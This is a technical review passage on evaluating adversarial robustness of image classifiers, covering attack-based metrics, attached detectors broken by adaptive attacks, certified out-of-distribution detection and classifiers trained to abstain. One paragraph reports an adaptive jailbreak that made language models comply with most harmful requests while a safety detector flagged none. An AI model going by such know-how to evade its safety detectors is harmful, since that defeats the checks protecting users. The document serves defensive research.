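In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) scored real networks by their average accuracy over perturbation sizes from zero to an upper limit, and the choice of limit alone changed the winner. They tried two limits for ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images: 16/255, beyond which they considered the changes visible, and 30/255, beyond which they thought people would no longer recognise the image. They compared several settings of a training method that keeps a network's outputs for original and perturbed images similar.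 One setting won by 44.7% to 44.3% with the lower limit but lost to the same rival by 28.1% to 29.7% with the higher one. The first difference is tiny, and both comparisons use a ten-step attack that probably overstates robustness.

The Defense Optimality Index avoids choosing a reference perturbation size by increasing the perturbation until the defence has failed on every image. But it gives a size at which people can't recognise the image the same weight as 2/255. A user who expects only small changes would want small sizes to count more, so the ranking is not neutral even without a reference size.

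Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose a different summary, the adversarial hypervolume. At each size, it uses the lowest confidence in the correct label that an attack can force, instead of only whether the label is right. With $m$ classes and confidence $f_y$ in the correct label $y$, the score at one size is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{\log f_y(x+\delta)}{\log m}\right)$$

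The hypervolume is the average of this score over the range of sizes. For CIFAR-10, full confidence scores 1, a confidence of 50% scores 0.70, and 10% or less scores 0. This measure can distinguish two networks with the same robust accuracy if one is much closer to making mistakes.

The hypervolume is a useful addition to robust accuracy but a poor replacement for it, because it also depends on how confident a network is. A network that labelled every image correctly at every size, but always with 40% confidence, would score only 0.60. An image that the network mislabels, with 30% confidence in the correct label and 60% in a wrong one, still scores 0.48. In the ℓ∞ tests by Guo and colleagues, a network with 72.4% accuracy at 8/255 had a hypervolume of 0.70, while one with 60.3% accuracy had 0.75. They suggest that the more robust networks may be less confident overall. Most of their accuracies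 are five to nine points higher than RobustBench's for the same networks, which suggests a weaker attack, but RobustBench also finds the first of these two networks more accurate, at 67.3% against 60.3%.

### A good rank under one norm

Each of these summaries uses a single norm, but the results of Scionis and colleagues vary more between norms than between perturbation sizes. The table shows ranks by area among the twenty CIFAR-10 networks.

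| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| Rade, first version | ℓ∞ | 19th | 16th | 13th | 9th |
| Rade, second version | ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |
| Zhong, second version | ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |

The accuracy gaps behind these rankings are large. At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, the Gowal network keeps 66.7% accuracy and the Jiang network 35.7%. At an ℓ1 size of 12, the Gowal network keeps only 7.8%, while the Jiang network keeps 51.7%. Training against three norms at once helped the Maini network under the sparser norms but left it fifteenth under ℓ∞. The two Rade networks share an architecture and a general training method, so the norm used in training probably explains much of the difference between them. A network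 by Stutz and colleagues ranks last under every norm, but it relies on rejecting low-confidence inputs, which this evaluation does not include as an option.

On ImageNet, three networks from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) rank in the top four under every norm, although they were trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. Singh, Croce and Hein changed both the training and the networks' first layers, most notably by replacing a layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers. These changes improved robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations, and even more so to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks unseen in training. A defence can thus resist kinds of perturbation it wasn't trained on, but a ranking under one norm can't show whether it does.

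### Rejecting a candidate early

Extra queries can only lower a model's measured curve. The larger ensembles of Scionis and colleagues contain the smaller ones, and for each image they keep the smallest successful change found so far. With $d_{4k}$, $d_{8k}$ and $d_{12k}$ for the distances found by the three ensembles,

$$d_{12k}(x) \le d_{8k}(x) \le d_{4k}(x)$$

This lets developers discard a weak candidate with fewer queries. Suppose they have tested their current defence with 12,000 queries per image. They test a new one with 4,000, and its curve is lower at every size. The remaining 8,000 queries could only lower the new curve further, so they can stop. Scionis and colleagues show this for the Maini network against the Gowal network under ℓ∞, where stopping early would avoid eight million passes through the network over 1,000 images. If the curves touch or cross, the developers continue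 the same run with more queries.

The early result is final only for this set of attacks. The current defence's curve is also an upper estimate, so if the attacks work badly against that defence, its true curve could lie below the candidate's. Only a certified lower bound for the current defence could rule this out. A mistake is unlikely for the Maini and Gowal networks, because they are about thirty points apart at 8/255 and AutoAttack gives almost the same figures.

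The index is less predictable than the curve and can rise with more queries. Under ℓ0, the Maini network's index rose from 60.8% with 4,000 queries to 64.6% with 12,000, because the frontier fell faster than the network's curve. The ranking of the models was more stable, and was the same for all three ensembles in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

### What the attacks can miss, and where RobustBench stands

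All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fairly test defences that hide their gradients or contain parts that gradients can't pass through. AutoAttack includes one attack that works without gradients, but even this is not always enough.

RobustBench lists both AutoAttack's result and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ had 99 entries, none dated later than 2024, and the best had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to an already trained network, would have led with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but an attack that replaced this operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. MeanSparse also drops from first to second place on the CIFAR-100 ranking, from 44.78% to 42.25%, behind a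 leader with 42.66%. The drop was much larger for a CIFAR-10 defence built on top of an existing robust network, which scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once attackers also tried perturbations made for the original network.

Each ranking still uses a single nonzero perturbation size. RobustBench also gives accuracy on unperturbed images, which provides a second point on each defence's accuracy curve, and two points are sometimes enough to reveal a crossing. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images and 73.71% at 8/255. The eighth-ranked defence, which combines a robust network with a more accurate one, has 95.23% and 68.06%. Their curves must cross between 0 and 8/255, but the ranking doesn't show where, and it contains no results for larger perturbations.

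## Detectors attached to an unchanged classifier

Training a classifier to resist perturbations usually makes it less accurate on unperturbed images. A developer can avoid this by leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a second network that rejects suspicious inputs. The classifier then assigns the same labels as before, but the system may give fewer correct answers because the detector also rejects some unperturbed inputs.

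### A small network that reads a finished classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this design on CIFAR-10. They trained a 32-layer classifier, which labelled 91.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. They then froze its weights and connected a detector, a small convolutional network, to one of its middle layers. The detector takes the layer's values for an image and outputs a probability that the image is adversarial.

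The detector was trained on 45,000 training images and an attacked version of each, so half of its examples were perturbed. The attacks were designed only to fool the classifier. The perturbations had ℓ∞ sizes from 1/255 to 4/255, too small for people to notice.

Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on a test set that was also half perturbed, where guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% on every attack that cut it below 10%. But these scores combine false rejections with missed attacks, and the researchers did not report the two rates separately. At 90% accuracy on this test set, the two rates add up to 20%, so the detector could be rejecting anywhere from none to a fifth of the unperturbed images.

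A detector trained at a small perturbation size also recognised larger perturbations fairly well, but one trained at a large size did poorly on smaller ones. The one exception was at the smallest ℓ2 size in a test on ten ImageNet classes, where the detector trained at that size did no better than guessing and one trained at three times the size reached 78%. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the small perturbations were detectable but hard to learn from. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a detector by Gong and colleagues, a separate network that reads the image itself, also did poorly on perturbations smaller than those it was trained on.

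Attackers can make changes smaller than the limit. Larger changes usually work better against an ordinary classifier, but they are often easier for a detector to spot. An evaluation that tests only changes of the maximum size can therefore miss the most harmful ones.

Metzen and colleagues also tried an attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together. At 1/255, it reduced the detector's accuracy almost to chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%. They then trained a new detector against attacks that kept adapting to it, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. This is a clear improvement, but at 70% accuracy, the rates of false rejections and missed attacks still add up to 60% if unperturbed and attacked images count equally.

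### Ten detectors under adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Metzen's and Gong's. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their developers had claimed. They then designed an attack for each detector, and all ten detectors failed.

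The detector of Metzen and colleagues, trained in the ordinary way, caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of stronger attacks that ignored the detector, but it also rejected 28% of unperturbed images. The adaptive attack evaded the detector completely, though it needed larger changes, which raised the mean ℓ2 distance from 0.169 to 0.227. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by one brightness level gives a distance of about 0.227, so the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

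The table gives the mean size of a successful change with and without five of the detectors.

| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the image (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading a middle layer (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Comparison with the last-layer values of training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
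| Disagreement between randomised runs of the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

On MNIST, the last two detectors forced the attacker to make changes large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the comparison with training images was useless, since the detector scored 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than their originals. The randomised detector made the attacker's changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

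Testing a detector only with attacks that weren't designed to evade it can overstate how well it works, because the detector may have learned to recognize an artifact of those attacks. One of the ten detectors relied on a statistical difference between real and adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits but which the attacks happened to change. An attacker could avoid changing those pixels, and the difference did not exist in CIFAR-10.

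One failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the attack may have been poorly designed. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the randomised detector left 60% of the adversarial images detected, but a better one succeeded 98% of the time.

Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of Metzen's type on separate halves of the MNIST training data and attacked one of them. The resulting images also evaded the other detector 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 28% larger.

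### The cost for unperturbed inputs

Every input the detector accepts keeps the classifier's label, however bad the detector is, so the first of the three guarantees about unperturbed inputs holds. The drawback is that the detector can wrongly reject unperturbed inputs.

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate and the detector rejects 2% of unperturbed inputs, independently of whether the classifier is right. The share that receives a correct label is then

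$$0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.931$$

Out of 1,000 unperturbed inputs, 931 get the correct label, 49 get a wrong one and 20 get none. The classifier alone would have labelled 19 of those 20 correctly, so counting all 20 as errors raises the standard error from 5% to 6.9%.

Rejections may not be independent of mistakes. If the detector rejects only inputs that the classifier mislabels, the correct share stays at 95%, and if it rejects only inputs that the classifier gets right, the share falls to 93%. Accuracy among accepted inputs does not measure this loss. It is still 95% if rejections are independent of mistakes and rises to 96.9% if the detector rejects only mislabelled inputs, although no additional input gets a correct label.

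The classifier that Carlini and Wagner used with Metzen's detector was 91.5% accurate. With a 28% false rejection rate, and again assuming independence, about 66% of unperturbed images would be accepted and correctly labelled. The adversarially trained network tested by Dong and colleagues labelled 87.3% correctly, so this detector would reduce accuracy far more than the robust training it was supposed to replace. Another of the ten detectors rejected 98% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

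### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

A low false-rejection rate can still produce far more false alarms than real ones. The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are:

$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,r}$$

Here $a$ is the share of inputs that are attacked, $t$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $r$ its false-rejection rate.

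Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacked, and the detector catches 90% of the attacks and falsely rejects 2% of the unperturbed inputs. It catches 900 attacks and misses 100. It also raises 19,980 false alarms, so 4.3% of its alarms are real. On a test set that is half perturbed, like the one Metzen and colleagues used, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

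Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-rejection rate. If one input in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught 90% of attacks at that setting, about 8% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-rejection rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

The burden of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a system could ask a person to check, or that a vehicle could stop driving itself. In the example, people would have to check 20,880 inputs to find 900 attacks. False alarms are less of a burden if the system can easily take another photograph instead.

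### Detectors trained against adaptive attacks

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, also trained detectors against attacks that target both networks. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a second full-size network as the detector. They trained it with an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 16/255 and reported that it resisted adaptive attacks "without sacrificing clean accuracy".

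Before this training, the detectors separated ordinary attacks from unperturbed images perfectly but mostly failed against adaptive ones. With the threshold set to reject 5% of unperturbed images, adaptive attacks succeeded 84% of the time on average on CIFAR-10, and at least 98% of the time on house-number images and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. After the training, adaptive attacks succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time on average, and no more than 6% of the time against any detector.

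The claim about accuracy concerns only the first promise, that accepted inputs keep their labels. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers scores 92.40% on unperturbed images both with and without RADAR, because RADAR does not change the classifier. But the attack results are based on an assumed rejection rate of 5% for unperturbed images. If these rejections are independent of the classifier's mistakes, only 87.8% of unperturbed images get a correct label, and the standard error rises from 7.6% to 12.2%. Lapid and colleagues also compare detectors at a setting that rejects half of unperturbed images, but they give no measured false-rejection rate for a detector at its normal threshold.

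The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) explains that the evaluation ignored the classifier's prediction whenever the detector raised an alarm. This seems to be why the classifier's score on attacked images, which is 0.35% without the detector, returns to 92.40% with it. The 92.40% appears to be accuracy among accepted images, a measure that false rejections barely affect.

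The results at different perturbation sizes also cast doubt on the attacks. In a comparison with other detectors, RADAR's robust accuracy was 99.2% at 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and 99.8% at 8/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the size limit, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change. The difference is small, but Lapid and colleagues report the same pattern more generally: attacks succeed up to 17% of the time, and less often as the limit grows. The attacks at large limits must therefore have missed smaller changes that work. For the weakest detector, the true success rate at 16/255 is at least 17%, while the highest rate reported at that size is 6%.

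In the same comparison, with 5% false rejections, the robust accuracy of another detector, DLA, fell from 62.6% at a perturbation size of 0.01 to 0% at 8/255. ContraNet, which compares an image with a reconstruction of it, fell only from 93.7% to 89.8%.

### Newer detectors

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports much weaker protection from a similar design. The second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original labels of attacked images. The system rejects an input when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

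On CIFAR-10 the system rejected 5.6% of unperturbed images. Adaptive attacks at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 got past the verifier in 57% of the cases where they had fooled the classifier. Under an ℓ2 limit of 3, this rose to 96%. The verifier had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but the change of norm may not explain the whole difference, because the ℓ2 limit also allowed larger perturbations. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1.74.

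The pair still labels more unperturbed images correctly than the verifier would alone. The classifier is 93.0% accurate, so the pair labels at least 87.4% of the images correctly, even if the classifier had labelled every rejected image correctly. The verifier scores 85.7% when used as a classifier.

It is hard to tell why RADAR appears so much stronger, because the two studies use different networks, training sizes and attack goals. RADAR may be the better detector, but the rising accuracy in its results suggests that weak attacks explain at least part of the gap. Tramèr's audit of 14 detector papers, discussed below, offers another way to judge whether such strong claims are plausible.

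Other recent work has moved towards testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between classifiers, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) both include such attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) instead looks for suspicious series of queries. An adaptive attack still succeeded against this detector, but only by adding a lot of noise. The paper argues that any adaptive attack would need similar noise, although it tested only known attacks.

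The clearest failure is that of a detector of unsafe inputs to language models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a test in which an adaptive attack made one model comply with 98% of 50 harmful requests and another with 94%. The detector flagged none of them, although the attack was not designed to evade it. The researchers therefore claim only that the detector can find new unsafe inputs from people who do not adapt to it.

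These results continue a long pattern of defences being broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that another group broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, and concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

### A certified discriminator beside the classifier

A proof would remove the doubt about weak attacks, but only for the inputs it covers. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2022) combines a classifier with a discriminator, a small network that judges whether an image is of the kind the classifier is meant to handle. The method, ProoD, concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. For example, a photograph of a house number is out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10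 classifier, whose classes are animals and vehicles.

Let $c_y(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$, $q(x)$ the discriminator's probability that the image is of the right kind, and $K$ the number of labels. ProoD's final probability is

$$p_y(x) = q(x)\,c_y(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

The discriminator multiplies every label's probability by the same positive number and then adds the same amount to each. The difference between two labels $y$ and $k$ becomes

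$$p_y(x) - p_k(x) = q(x)\,\big(c_y(x) - c_k(x)\big)$$

Since $q(x)$ is always above zero, the top label cannot change. With ten labels, if the classifier gives "dog" 80% and "cat" 15%, and $q(x)$ is 0.5, ProoD gives them 45% and 12.5%. The discriminator only lowers the confidence, so a system that rejects low-confidence inputs may falsely reject some.

ProoD preserves the labels of the classifier inside it. Meinke and colleagues train that classifier together with a discriminator that is already trained and stays fixed, because this gives stronger guarantees than training the two separately. The classifier may therefore label some images differently from one trained alone, but its overall accuracy is nearly the same. On CIFAR-10 it was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for a normally trained network, and on CIFAR-100 it was 77.16%, compared with 77.38%.

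The certificate limits how confident ProoD can become when an attacker perturbs an out-of-distribution input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p_y(x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} q(x')$$

With ten labels, if the verifier proves that $q$ stays below 0.2 around an image of a house number, no permitted change to that image can push ProoD's confidence above 28%. The certificate does not prevent confident errors on images from the classifier's own categories. If an attacker perturbs an image of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog", the discriminator may still correctly recognize that the image belongs to one of those categories, and ProoD then outputs "dog" with high confidence.

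Even for out-of-distribution inputs, the guarantees are modest. Meinke and colleagues measured how often a random CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a random image of a house number, and found that it did in 98.3% of pairs without an attack. When an attacker could change each house-number image by up to 0.01, the certificate guaranteed 53.3%, and the strongest attack reduced the share to 54.1%. The certificate is therefore nearly exact, but the share it guarantees is little better than chance. In practice, a system also needs a confidence threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, neither ProoD nor any other method of the time could guarantee a useful rejection rate for perturbed out-of-distribution inputs.

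Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out perturbed ordinary images, because robustness to them usually reduces accuracy. A developer who needs both kinds of protection can put a robustly trained classifier inside ProoD, but then has to accept the lower accuracy.

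## Classifiers trained to lose confidence as perturbations grow

A classifier usually gives every label a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If confidence fell whenever someone perturbed an image, a developer could reject low-confidence images without a second network. Adversarial training does not produce this behaviour, because it encourages high confidence on perturbed images too. Attackers can often use perturbations slightly larger than those used in training to make the classifier confidently wrong.

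Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained networks to become less confident as the perturbation grows. They expected this behavior to extend to larger and unfamiliar perturbations, because a network can sensibly be uncertain about any image far from its training data, whereas no single confident label would be right for all such images.

### A training target that flattens with distance

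Half of the images in each training batch stay unperturbed. For each of the others, an attack looks for the perturbation δ, of ℓ∞ size at most ε, that gives some wrong label the most confidence. The network then learns to output a mixture of the correct answer and complete uncertainty:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

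Here onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct label $y$, $K$ is the number of labels, and $\rho$ controls how quickly the target flattens. Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$ and, for CIFAR-10, a training perturbation size of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The table shows the resulting targets.

| Perturbation size | λ | Target for the correct label | Target for each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
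| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.003 | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.015 | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At a perturbation of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level, the target confidence has already fallen to 41%. Neither the strict nor the loose count penalizes rejecting such an image, which is one reason to make the penalty for rejection depend on perturbation size. The correct label's lead over every other label equals λ, so at 0.015 it is only a tenth of a percentage point. The training target therefore does little to keep the network labelling perturbed images correctly, and nearly all of the network's protection has to come from rejection.

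Training sets no target for perturbations larger than ε. Stutz and colleagues expected the network to stay uncertain on them because the target is already almost uniform across the classes for perturbations close to size ε, but they did not prove that it does.

The method also avoids a conflict between nearby images of different classes. Stutz and colleagues analyse a problem with only two inputs, exactly ε apart and with different labels. Suppose 70% of the data lies at one point and 30% at the other. Adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so its best classifier gives the majority label everywhere, with an error of 30%. Confidence-calibrated training labels both points correctly, because its target at distance ε gives the two labels equal probability. This result concerns only unperturbed inputs, since no classifier that labels both points correctly can be robust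 at size ε.

### A threshold set on unperturbed images

To set the rejection threshold, Stutz and colleagues set aside 1,000 test images and kept those the network labelled correctly without perturbation. They chose the confidence level that 99% of these images reached, which was about 0.6 for house numbers (SVHN). The network rejects every input with lower confidence. Stutz and colleagues didn't use attacked images to choose the threshold, so it isn't tuned to a particular attack.

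The 99% is a measured rate. On CIFAR-10, about 900 of the 1,000 images were correctly labelled, so the threshold depends on the nine or so with the lowest confidence. On new images of the same kind, the network could easily reject 0.5% or 1.5% of those it labels correctly, and the rate could be very different on other kinds of images. The rate also covers only unperturbed images. A certificate would have to prove that no permitted change to a given image produces a wrong label with confidence above the threshold. Stutz and colleagues tested for such changes only with attacks.

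They report errors as a share of accepted images. The table adds the standard error defined earlier, which counts rejections as errors. It is calculated by assuming that the network rejects exactly 1% of the images it would label correctly.

| Data | Error without rejection | Error among accepted images | Standard error with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
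| CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 11.0% |

Rejection lowers the reported error on all three datasets, although fewer images get a correct label. Out of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network alone labels 899 correctly and 101 incorrectly. With rejection, it accepts about 954 and labels 890 of them correctly and 64 incorrectly, an error of about 6.7% among accepted images. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives that error as 8.7%.

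Unlike the attached detectors above, this training changes the whole network, so its labels may differ from those of an ordinary classifier, though its accuracy is close. Before rejection, the error on CIFAR-10 was 8.3% for an ordinarily trained network and 16.6% for one trained adversarially on half of each batch. On MNIST and SVHN, the calibrated networks had slightly lower errors than the ordinary ones.

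### Larger sizes and other norms

Stutz and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, of size 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two datasets. They then tested larger ℓ∞ perturbations (0.4 for MNIST and 0.06 for the others) and, with limits in the same order, perturbations in ℓ2 (3 and 2), ℓ1 (18 and 24) and ℓ0 (15 and 10). They combined seven attacks and kept the worst result for each image. The table compares the robust errors with those of networks trained adversarially on half of each batch. Those networks also reject low-confidence images, at their own 99% threshold.

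| Data and training | ℓ∞, training size | ℓ∞, larger size | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 1.7% | 100.0% | 81.5% | 24.6% | 23.9% |
| MNIST, calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 14.8% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 73.6% |
| SVHN, calibrated | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
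| CIFAR-10, calibrated | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

These error figures exclude images that the network rejects under every permitted change. Few images are excluded, because the permitted changes include leaving the image unchanged, and the network accepts 99% of the unperturbed images it labels correctly. The figures are therefore close to the loose count.

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network has lower error than the calibrated network at a perturbation size of 0.3. At 0.4, attacks on the adversarially trained network succeed on every image, while the calibrated network's error rises only to 11.9%. The ranking also reverses on CIFAR-10, but at 0.06 both methods fail on more than 90% of images.

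The measured ℓ2 errors of the calibrated networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are too low. Changing every colour value by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.66, so an ℓ2 limit of 2 allows every change that an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 allows. The true ℓ2 error should therefore be at least about as high as the ℓ∞ error, but the measured error falls from 68.4% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.1% to 29.0% on SVHN. Even if every image that could have dropped out of the ℓ∞ calculation did, the ℓ2 errors should be at least about 61% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on SVHN. The calibrated networks may still do better than the adversarially trained ones, which fail almost completely, but these results don't show by how much.

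Other tests also suggest that these networks are hard to attack. On SVHN, the strongest single run produced an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so one run found nearly all the errors. The main attack started from the original image and undid any step that failed to increase the confidence in a wrong label. It reached an error of 4.0% after 40 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. From a random starting point, it reached only 5.2% after 2,000 steps. This is probably because confidence barely changes around the image, so its gradient gives the attack little guidance. Stutz and colleagues regard the difficulty as a strength of the method, but it also makes the robust errors they report less certain.

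The method did best on images far from the data. On all three datasets, the calibrated networks rejected every image produced by an attack that started from random noise. The adversarially trained networks accepted 75% to 100% of such images.

### The same model with rejection switched off

The network that came last in the 2026 comparison is a classifier of this kind. Scionis and colleagues cite the conference version of the confidence-calibration paper for it, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at the customary ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes. They counted an attack as successful whenever a wrong label had the highest score, however low its confidence. This is easy to achieve because the network is trained to give the correct label almost no lead at most perturbation sizes.

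Stutz and colleagues had already measured how much the network depends on rejection. Under one of their attacks, turning rejection off raised its robust error on CIFAR-10 from 63.0% to 95.0%, which removed most of its protection. The same change raised an adversarially trained network's error only from 60.9% to 61.3%.

A minimum-norm attack can take rejection into account with one more condition, which requires the network to accept the wrong label:

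$$ \max_c p_c(x+\delta) \geq \tau$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$ and $\tau$ is the rejection threshold. Under the strict count, the CIFAR-10 curve would start at about 89.0% instead of 89.9%, because the network rejects some unperturbed images, but it would fall more slowly. It would still be well below the leading ℓ∞ curves. At 0.03, the calibrated network has an error of 68.4%, or an accuracy of 31.6%, while the best networks in the comparison keep an accuracy of about 68% at 8/255.

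### Abstaining near the boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, used distance instead of confidence to decide when to reject an input. Their simpler method takes an adversarially trained classifier and abstains on every input within distance γ of a boundary between labels.

Suppose γ is 3/255 and the classifier correctly labels an image that is 5/255 from the boundary. An attacker must change the image by 5/255 to reach the boundary and by more than 3/255 beyond that to leave the abstention zone, so a limit of 8/255 is not enough. But the classifier also rejects an unperturbed image that is 2/255 from the boundary, even if its label would have been correct.

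Laidlaw and Feizi describe this trade-off with a function $F(t)$, the share of inputs whose signed distance to the boundary is below $t$. The distance counts as negative if the classifier mislabels the input. Then

$$\text{standard error} = F(\gamma), \qquad R_{\text{loose}}(\varepsilon) \leq F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$$

A wider abstention zone raises the first quantity and lowers the second. The theorem assumes exact distances, which are impractical to compute for a large network, so Laidlaw and Feizi instead attack every incoming input and abstain if the attack changes its label within distance γ. This is slow, and if the attack misses a nearby boundary, the classifier may accept an input it should have rejected.

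Their other method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains the classifier and the abstention region together by adding an abstain class. On attacked training images, one version of the loss is

$$\big(-\log p_y\big)\big(-\log p_\bot\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $p_\bot$ the probability of rejection. The loss is small if either probability is close to 1, so the network can learn where to abstain instead of using the same distance everywhere. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255. The weight is the importance of the attacked images in training.

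| Method | Unperturbed: correct | Unperturbed: rejected | Unperturbed: wrong | Loose robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Abstain within 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Abstain within 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, weight 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, weight 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, weight 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

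CARL with weight 1/2 correctly labeled slightly more images than the rule with a 4/255 zone and had a slightly lower robust error. The true advantage may be larger, because Laidlaw and Feizi used six attacks on CARL and only one on the simpler rule. On MNIST, CARL more than halved the robust error at the same error on unperturbed images.

Accuracy among accepted images would make the same network look much better. With weight 1/2, this accuracy is 98%, but the network labels only 64.4% of unperturbed images correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi avoid this problem by counting abstentions on unperturbed images as errors, but they keep that error separate from the robust error. The strict count includes both. For the 8/255 zone, it is at least 50.3%, because that share of unperturbed images gets no correct label. This minimum is barely below the 50.9% for the classifier that never abstains.

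### Predicting the probability of the correct label

Confidence is an imperfect guide to rejection because a network can be confident in a wrong label. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore considers the probability that the network gives to the correct label, called true confidence. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies when the threshold accepts 95% of correctly labelled inputs.

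| Network and input | No rejection | Rejection by confidence | Rejection by true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, unperturbed | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarial training, attacked | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |
| Ordinary training, attacked | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100.0% |

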